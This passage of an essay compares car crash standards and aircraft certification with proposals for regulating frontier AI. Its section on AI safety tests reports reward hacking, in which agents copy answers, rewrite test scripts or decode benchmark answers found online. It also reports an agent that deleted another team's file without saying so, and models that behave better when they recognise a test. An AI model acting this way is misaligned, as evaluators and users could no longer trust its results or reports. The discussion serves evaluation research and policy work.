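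In 1997 NHTSA let carmakers use a gentler sled test for unbelted occupants, and carmakers quickly reduced the force of their airbags. Over the first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 airbag deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for the 1996 and 1997 models. The redesign does not explain all of the fall, because parents also moved more young children to the back seat. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70 to 90 percent between 1995 and 1999.

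The 2000 rule added test dummies representing a small woman and children of several ages. It required an airbag either to switch off when a child was in front of it or to open gently enough not to cause serious injury. It also cut the maximum speed of the crash test with unbelted dummies to 25 miles an hour.

### Why NHTSA turned from rules to recalls

Mashaw and Harfst see Standard 208 as part of a wider pattern. Congress had created NHTSA mainly to write rules that would push carmakers to adopt new technology, and had added recalls almost as an afterthought. The courts reversed those priorities. The agency lost six of the ten cases on its rules between 1968 and 1978, partly because judges wanted real-world evidence for equipment that hardly anyone had used yet. In recall cases, judges accepted that repeated failures of a safety part were enough to show a defect, even if no one had been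 injured.

Congress and the White House also pushed NHTSA away from writing new rules and toward recalls. The 1974 law that banned the interlock also strengthened recalls, and presidents later required cost-benefit reviews of new rules but not of recalls. Inside the agency, lawyers and economists gained power over the safety engineers, and the enthusiastic head of rulemaking went to work at a research facility in East Liberty, Ohio. When NHTSA returned to writing major rules after 2002, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing, so they had little reason to sue.

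Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed this account before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He agreed that output had fallen, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–76 to 19 in 1977–86. But he argued that NHTSA had continued to issue many rules after its defeats, and that the defeats had not caused recalls to rise. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) is also more favorable, and presents the American system as able to adapt to new technology.

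Counting documents shows how active an agency is, but a minor amendment counts as much as an airbag rule. Mashaw and Harfst have better evidence on what the rules achieved. NHTSA reviewed 59 standards in 2004 and found more than a negligible effect on the cost or weight of passenger cars for only nine. Their case against the courts is weaker, because ten lawsuits are a small sample, and the interlock and Reagan's election would have discouraged rulemaking even if NHTSA had won all ten.

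The number of deaths caused by the delay is also uncertain. In 1980 NHTSA expected passive restraints to save 9,000 lives a year. By 2000 it expected airbags to save about 3,200 a year once every vehicle had them, largely because many more people were wearing belts. Even at the lower figure, each year of delay eventually led to thousands of deaths. But the airbags of the 1970s might also have killed children, and nobody had a test that would have shown this.

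### What an AI standard would need

An AI standard that worked like Standard 208 would need a defined harm, a test that others could repeat, and a pass mark tied to the harm. The existing candidates are much better at defining the harm than at providing such a test or pass mark.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with international and company proposals. All of them would have a developer write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess its model's risks and reduce them. Current state bills define the harm they cover in numbers, typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law, let the developer choose the tests and limits, which is rather like letting Ford write Standard 208 for its own cars. A company can break the California law by failing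 to follow its own framework.

The AI companies' frameworks mostly describe dangerous capabilities. For example, the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "high" threshold that a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This threshold is tied to a harm, but deciding whether a model has crossed it takes expert judgement, which the Sixth Circuit would not have called objective.

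The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code requires developers to set measurable risk tiers and run reproducible evaluations, but it does not prescribe the tests or the pass marks.

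The standards bodies have concentrated on how organisations manage AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, issued in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a voluntary process for finding and handling risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation complies. Neither document requires a model to achieve a particular safety result.

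| | Defined harm | Repeatable test | Pass mark tied to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 208 | Injuries in a crash | Specified crash and dummy | Numerical injury limits |
| Company frameworks | Yes, mostly as dangerous capabilities | Chosen by each company | In words, and open to judgement |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks | Required, but not specified | Set by each company |
| California and New York laws | Deaths, injuries or financial damage | None specified | None specified |
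| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to each organisation | None specified | None specified |

Computing power, which lawmakers use to decide which models to cover, has the opposite weakness. Two engineers can count the operations in a training run and get roughly the same number, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the model could do.

Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, and two co-authors argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top scores on benchmarks, evaluators often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate may no longer hold once a system changes. They still want work on a new oversight body to go ahead, and they want money from outside the industry to pay for defining "safe" and "tested".

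One reply is that car standards also began with crude measures. The head injury criterion grew out of experiments in which researchers dropped cadavers' heads onto hard surfaces and recorded when the skulls cracked. The first crash test dummies were poor, and NHTSA learned how to improve them by using them.

The history supports only part of that reply. The court would not let NHTSA enforce a limit with a dummy that gave inconsistent results, so the crude test delayed the rule. The early standards that took effect quickly were mostly simpler. Congress had told the agency to base its first standards on existing ones, and many of the devices they required were already in at least half of new cars.

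Crash researchers also had the advantage that the human body stays the same. A limit that protects a skull in one car protects it in the next, so knowledge builds up over decades. AI evaluators lack this advantage, and may learn little about a later model with better tools from testing whether an earlier one can help a novice make a weapon. Publishing tests is also harder for them. NHTSA publishes complete drawings of its dummies so that carmakers can repeat its tests, but an AI developer could train a model on published test questions, which would make a high score uninformative.

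Regulators could start with requirements that are easier to verify, such as protection against theft of a model's parameters, just as NHTSA started with belts and door locks. In the CSIS comparison, the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did, which suggests legislators are already taking the easier route. Such rules can bring careless developers up to the level of careful ones. But they would not force the leading companies to develop safeguards that none has yet built, which is what Congress wanted from car standards in 1966.

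## Crash tests, public ratings and designing to the test

Cars must meet Standard 208 to be legal, but buyers can't use it to tell which of two legal cars is safer. Crash ratings provide that information. NHTSA began its New Car Assessment Program in 1978, under a 1972 law on consumer information. Carmakers break no law by scoring badly, but many buyers look at the ratings, and Claims Journal (2025) reports that carmakers covet five stars for that reason.

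### From a crash to a star rating

NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) set out most of the present American method for rating cars. In the frontal test, the car hits a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour. Standard 208 originally used 30, and because energy rises with the square of speed, a car in the ratings test must absorb 36 percent more energy. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, with one the size of a small woman beside it. In one side test, a moving barrier strikes the car at 38.5 miles an hour, and in the other, the car slides into a pole at 20. NHTSA estimates the risk of rolling over from the car's width, the height of its centre of gravity and how it handles a sharp steering manoeuvre.

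In the frontal crash test, sensors in the dummies record the acceleration of the head, the load on the neck, the compression of the chest and the force along each thigh. NHTSA converts each reading into a probability of injury, using curves that researchers fitted largely to experiments on cadavers and animals. For the larger dummy, a force of *F* kilonewtons on the thigh gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(5.7949 − 0.5196*F*)). A force of three kilonewtons therefore gives a 1.4 percent chance of a thigh or knee injury.

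The agency then treats injuries to different parts of the body as independent. If the four probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄). For example, the driver dummy might record a head injury score of 300, a neck score of 0.30, 25 millimetres of chest compression and 3 kilonewtons of force on the thigh. The curves give injury risks of 0.9, 6.7, 2.6 and 1.4 percent, and the combined risk is 11.2 percent.

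A risk below 10 percent earns five stars, 10 to 15 percent four, 15 to 20 percent three, 20 to 40 percent two, and anything higher earns one. The driver's seat in this example gets four stars. NHTSA chose 15 percent as the dividing line between three and four stars because it was the average for 2008 models. The overall rating is a weighted average of the results for frontal crashes (5/12), side crashes (4/12) and rollovers (3/12).

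Star ratings look more precise than the injury science behind them. The curve used to estimate neck injury risk gives 3.8 percent even when the neck bears no load, which is more than a third of the risk allowed for five stars. Frontal ratings are also comparable only between cars of similar weight, because hitting a fixed wall resembles hitting a car of the same weight. If a small five-star car collides with a heavy four-star car, the driver of the small car may be less well protected.

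The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has published its own frontal ratings since 1995. Its original test drives 40 percent of the car's width into a crushable barrier at 40 miles an hour, so less of the front structure absorbs the energy. IIHS grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based on both the dummy's readings and how far the structure pushes into the cabin. Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, published its first results in 1997. It covers pedestrians and crash prevention as well as occupants, and a car must reach a minimum in every area to get five stars. NHTSA's weighted average, by contrast, lets a strong result in one test make up for a weak one in another.

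### Whether people survive more often in better-rated cars

NHTSA (1994) checked its frontal scores against 396 real head-on collisions between cars of model years 1979 to 1991 in which both drivers wore belts. Because both drivers are in the same crash, differences in roads and mileage do not affect the comparison. The analysis adjusted for the weights of the cars and the age and sex of the drivers. A driver in a car with a good score was 20 to 25 percent less likely to die than one in a car with a poor score.

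Later studies of the other programmes found larger differences. The IIHS figures come from its own researchers, and the Euro NCAP figure from a 2010 study of Swedish crashes by Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall.

| Test | Cars compared | Reduction in risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA frontal | Good score against poor, head-on collisions | 20–25% |
| IIHS moderate overlap | Good against poor, frontal crashes | 46% |
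| IIHS side | Good against poor, left-side crashes | 70% |
| Euro NCAP overall | Five stars against two, collisions between cars | 68%, give or take 32 points |

The Swedish estimate is imprecise because few people died in the five-star cars. For fatal and serious injuries together, the same study found a reduction of only 23 percent, with a much narrower margin of error. The rows cover different crashes and generations of car, so they can't be used to rank the programmes. But three organisations with different tests all found that people in better-rated cars died less often, which is good evidence that the tests measure real differences in safety.

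It is harder to show that publishing the ratings made cars safer. Fewer than 30 percent of the 1979 models that NHTSA tested would have earned four or five stars for the driver, compared with 98 percent of 2007 models. NHTSA attributes the improvement to carmakers' response to the ratings. But airbags became compulsory over the same period, so some of the improvement came from Standard 208, which required them. By 2007 almost every car had four or five stars, so the ratings did little to help buyers compare cars. The 2008 method made those ratings harder to earn.

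Safety ratings have to be updated to stay useful, and carmakers can delay the updates. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian protection and four more driver-assistance technologies to its ratings program for 2026 models. According to Claims Journal, it postponed these changes to 2027 after a group representing nearly all the major carmakers complained that the agency had not published the pedestrian crash test procedures.

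### Stronger on the driver's side

By 2012 most models had been earning good ratings in the IIHS moderate overlap test for years, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS introduced a small overlap test, in which only the outer 25 percent of the car's front hits the barrier, as when a car clips a tree or a pole. Such a crash misses the car's main front structure. In response, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

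IIHS had always run the test on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver. When its engineers removed the bumper covers from seven small SUVs with good ratings, two looked different on the left and right. The engineers then crashed all seven on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and its door opened. Two of the SUVs that looked symmetrical also had much more intrusion on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used thicker or stronger metal only on the left.

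IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so improving that side first was not fraud, and drivers did gain protection. But buyers were mistaken if they assumed that a good rating also covered the front passenger.

IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V on the passenger's side in the older moderate overlap test, and both did well. Carmakers had a reason to strengthen both sides against that test, because they sell many of the same models in countries where people drive on the left and testers hit the other side of the car. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to strengthen both sides against it.

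IIHS considered choosing which side of the car to test at random, as it already did for roof strength, according to Kelsey Mays of Cars.com. Instead, it began separate passenger-side ratings in October 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). These were different models from the SUVs tested earlier, so comparing the two groups does not show how much carmakers had improved between the tests.

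### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen went much further, in a test of pollution rather than safety. Software in its diesel cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to work out whether the car was in an official emissions test. In a laboratory, the car runs on rollers and nobody turns the wheel. The software switched on the full pollution controls during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

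Researchers found this by measuring cars outside the laboratory. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had engineers at West Virginia University drive diesel cars on American roads with portable emissions equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. California's air regulator investigated, and Volkswagen offered a recall that did not solve the problem. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

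The US Environmental Protection Agency then told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions it would not announce in advance. From September 2017 the European Union required new diesel and petrol models to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. It initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, so the new test reduced the gap between road and laboratory emissions but did not eliminate it.

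### What happens in an AI safety test

Many recent tests of AI agents measure reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks while violating the intent of the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) builds such a test from programming problems. The agent gets a folder containing a file for its solution, a set of test cases and a script that runs the solution against them. Because the agent can read and edit everything in the folder, it can pass without solving the problem, either by copying the expected answers into its program or by rewriting the script so that every solution passes.

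The researchers hold back up to ten of the original test cases, which the agent knows nothing about. A program that contains only copied answers should fail these. They also check whether the agent has edited the test files, and have a second AI model read its work. The second model was very good at catching clear cases, and the hidden test cases added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so a program can detect when an agent takes one.

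The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, is the nearest thing to a public crash rating for this behaviour. It has 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private. The reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

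The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8), so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance. A single overall star rating would hide the fact that Google's newest models did much better on a different benchmark, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

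In 2008, NHTSA refused to let carmakers rate their own cars, partly because a maker could run several tests and report only the best result. Most public data on AI safety still come from the developers. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to developers. IIHS has a simpler incentive, since its funders are insurers, who pay claims when people are hurt.

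Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found rates as low as zero. Yet all five frontier models in a UK government study of cybersecurity tasks cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the more capable models in that study were no more prone to cheating, and that the researchers attributed the differences between models to training methods. If they are right, developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train models.

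Cheating also makes other tests less reliable. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity problems. They passed 41.5 percent on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Strict instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system, and four models cheated more under some of the instructions. As with the small overlap test, fixing the specific problem that testers had named left other problems in place.

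### Models that recognise a test

A crash test can be unrepresentative, as the small overlap test was, but a car's structure responds to a given impact in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI model's behaviour, however, can depend on whether its input looks like a test, much as Volkswagen's software reduced a car's emissions when it detected an emissions test.

The error in the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests, and misbehaves at rate *a* in those and at rate *b* otherwise. The measured rate is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. If the model recognises 80 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 5 percent of the time otherwise, testers will measure a rate of 1 percent. In ordinary use, where little looks like a test, the rate will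 be close to 5 percent.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests by asking them whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. In March 2026, Anthropic found that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

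In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported replaying a July test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may have attacked less because they are better behaved, because they are better at recognising tests, or both. Counting their statements about being tested can't show which, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

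Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote a test mode into their engine software, and researchers who later examined the software were able to find it. An AI model can learn during training to recognize when it is being tested, without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet read a model's parameters the way an engineer reads code.

Testers can partly address the problem of models recognising tests. They can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real work, although a more capable model may notice whatever clues remain. They can also look for the internal signals that appear when a model recognises a test, and suppress them. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose in some tests, which suggests that the model had been behaving better because it recognised them. Training a model not to mention tests would be a mistake, because it would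 remove the evidence that the model recognises them and might not stop it from doing so.

Measuring how AI models behave in actual use is the closest equivalent to West Virginia's portable equipment, but the public records are limited. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving and classes 121 as severe. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has 44 better-documented cases. Neither collection is enough to calculate how often each model misbehaves, because that also requires data on how much people used it. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving two models the same real jobs and checking whether the one with the better rating caused less harm, much as NHTSA compared cars that had collided head-on.

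## Approval of aircraft designs before use

A carmaker that gets a poor crash rating only loses customers, but an airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design. Amodei and others most want to copy this part of aviation regulation for frontier models.

### From application to first passenger

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides design approval into seven phases. The process starts when the maker briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies for a type certificate. The FAA appoints a project manager and makes a first assessment of the risks.

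The FAA and the manufacturer then settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. For a large airliner, most of these come from Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, in the version in force when the manufacturer applied. Old rules may not fit a new design, so the FAA can add special conditions for novel features, grant exemptions, or accept an alternative that is equally safe. The existing rules did not cover the fire risk of the lithium-ion batteries that Boeing chose for its 787, so in 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for them.

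For each rule, the maker then writes a means of compliance, which is a plan to show by calculation, simulation, inspection or test that the design complies. The FAA reviews these plans before the main tests begin, so that both sides know what will count as a pass.

The maker then carries out the analysis and ground tests. For instance, it loads the wing to one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and shows that everyone in a full cabin can get out in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings. The company's pilots fly the aircraft first, and the FAA's pilots join the flight tests after the agency reviews the early results. If the design meets every rule on the list, the FAA issues the type certificate.

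A type certificate approves a set of drawings and specifications. It does not authorise anyone to fly a particular aircraft, according to the textbook *Airworthiness*. The maker also needs a production certificate, and to get one it must show that its factories can build the design consistently. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under the FAA's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, this certificate means the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

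The FAA says a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years to certify, and a modified version of an existing type takes three to five. Siemens, which sells software to aircraft makers, says certifying the Boeing 787 took eight years, with 4,645 hours of flight tests and more than 200,000 hours of work by FAA experts. It puts the cost of certifying a commercial aircraft at $100 million, but any such figure is rough because makers would do much of the testing anyway. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* describes long delays to three Boeing models and an FAA plan to save time by updating its rules so that new designs need fewer exemptions and special conditions.

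### One failure in a billion hours

Many of the rules resemble car standards, with a test and a pass mark. The rule on aircraft systems is different, because it limits how often things may go wrong. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
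| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators wanted system failures of all kinds to cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, they assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they set the limit for each at a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

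The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. Airlines flew about 89 million hours in 2025, if their 38.7 million flights averaged 2.3 hours. Over that many hours, a hundred types of failure, each occurring exactly as often as the limit allows, would have caused about nine crashes. Airlines had eight fatal accidents that year from all causes, including pilot error and weather, so aircraft systems probably do better than the rule requires.

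Flight tests cannot show that a design meets the limit, because they would take too long. Suppose failures happen at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−*λn*). If testers see none, they can rule out with 95 percent confidence any rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. Those are the rates above about 3/*n*. To rule out rates above one in a billion per hour, testers would therefore need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly that long.

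Boom Supersonic's *The Path to Commercial Service* puts flight testing for a typical subsonic airliner at about 3,000 hours. If nothing fails in that time, the testers have shown only that the failure rate is below one in a thousand per hour. They would need a million times as many hours to show that it meets the target of one in a billion.

### Multiplying small numbers

Engineers close most of that gap with redundancy. A failure rate of one in 100,000 hours is easy enough to measure, since it takes only 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 pumps on a test bench can complete in about four months. If an aircraft has two such pumps and can fly with either, the chance of both failing independently in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

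A fault tree applies the same reasoning to a whole system. The engineer starts with a catastrophic event and works back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The engineer multiplies the probabilities where several failures must happen together, and adds them where any one would be enough. Suppose an aircraft loses its flight controls if all three control channels fail or if both power supplies fail. Each channel has a one in 10,000 chance of failing per hour, and each power supply has a one in 50,000 chance. The channels contribute 10⁻¹² and the power supplies 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the total is less than half the limit of 10⁻⁹.

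This works only if the failures are independent. If one in 10,000 channel failures has a cause, such as a fire, that disables all three channels, that alone adds 10⁻⁸ to the probability of losing all three, ten times the limit. Makers must look separately for common causes. With narrow exceptions, they must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and they must remove hidden failures as far as practical. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the criteria uniform across systems, including flight controls and engines.

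The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is rare enough, and the Boeing 787's batteries show why. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In February 2013, the head of the NTSB pointed out that two batteries had failed seriously in fewer than 100,000 flight hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two failures in that time would have been at most about one in 20,000.

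### Why software is different

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no one can show such low failure rates for software. Software fails because of mistakes that are there from the first day, not because it wears out. Every copy has the same mistakes, so three computers running the same program will fail together when they all receive an input that triggers one.

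One possible remedy is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the computers vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second, the vote would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions failed independently, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they didn't. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that three particular versions rarely fail together would take as much testing as showing that one version rarely fails.

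The aviation industry regulates how programmers work. DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts, sorts software into five levels according to the worst failure it could cause. Software at the top level must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check 30 of them. Programmers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code. They must also test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program that permits reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle needs at least three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

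Following DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, does not show how often the software will fail. The best evidence that the standard works is that airliners have rarely, if ever, crashed because software failed to follow its specification. The specification can still be wrong, as it was for the 737 MAX, whose software did what its designers had specified.

Other researchers broadly support Butler and Finelli, with some exceptions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that reliability can be measured in at least one useful case, and warned that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems. If a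 program acts only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check it in 16 days. The exception does not cover flight control computers, which act ten times a second or more.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

Amodei wants a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

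He concedes two common objections to regulation. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is hard to control. He says these objections weighed heavily in 2023 and 2024, when it was still unclear what form the risks would take, so Anthropic began by supporting transparency laws, including California's S.B. 53 in 2025. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned out to pose real dangers to cybersecurity. But he warns against fixed lists of requirements, because Anthropic found with its own safety policy that unimportant items can take up 95 percent of the effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A certification basis is a list of this kind, though the FAA can add special conditions to it.

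The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for the four risks and publish the results. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it.

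The framework is considerably weaker than type certification. An aircraft cannot enter service until the FAA approves its design, but under the framework a developer could release a model unless an agency stepped in. Developers would have to engage evaluators "regularly", which need not mean before each release. Anthropic presents several options for the agency's power to block models. In the main version, the agency could act if a developer had skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then impose fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, whereas the FAA decides for itself whether a design complies. Another would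 require the agency to go to court for every remedy.

Anthropic is cautious because a broad power to block models could invite political favouritism or arbitrary decisions. Within days of the proposal, the company accused the government of acting without a fair process.

### The June order and the export controls

President Donald Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not set up reviews for biological weapons or loss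 of control, and it does not give the government power to block a model that does badly.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Many people describe this as ruling out mandatory licensing, but it does not affect any powers the government has under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

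On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before exporting either one or giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both for everyone.

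The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the danger was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration as saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards to the full cyberattack abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known software flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

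Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global. Asked whether his own bureau had done an analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

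The Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In the letter partly lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had "effectively established a licensing regime", and that the regime was arbitrary. Lawyers questioned whether export law applied. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review said it was unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

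The decision was comparable to licensing in its effect, because Anthropic could not offer the models abroad without permission. But an aircraft maker knows the rules and the tests years before the FAA decides, whereas Anthropic had no published standard to meet and learned of the decision three days after release. Anthropic's complaint was about the process, and in the same statement it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

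### What would not carry over

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can copy what they are testing. A million copies of a model could together run for 3 billion hours in about four months. But the 3/*n* rule holds only if the tests resemble actual use and testers recognise failures. Both conditions are doubtful for a model that can detect when it is being tested and whose answers may be hard to check. Three million tests without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a million, but a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail a thousand times daily.

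Engineers cannot use a fault tree to estimate how often an AI model will fail, because a model has no parts with known failure rates, as an aircraft has pumps. Its billions of parameters work together, and nobody can say how often one of them "fails". The nearest thing to redundancy is a set of separate safeguards. Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block them, and monitors for misuse. Attackers look for requests that get past more than one safeguard, so the safeguards' misses are unlikely to be independent. Two safeguards that each missed 1 percent of attacks would therefore probably miss more together than the one in 10,000 expected if their misses were independent.

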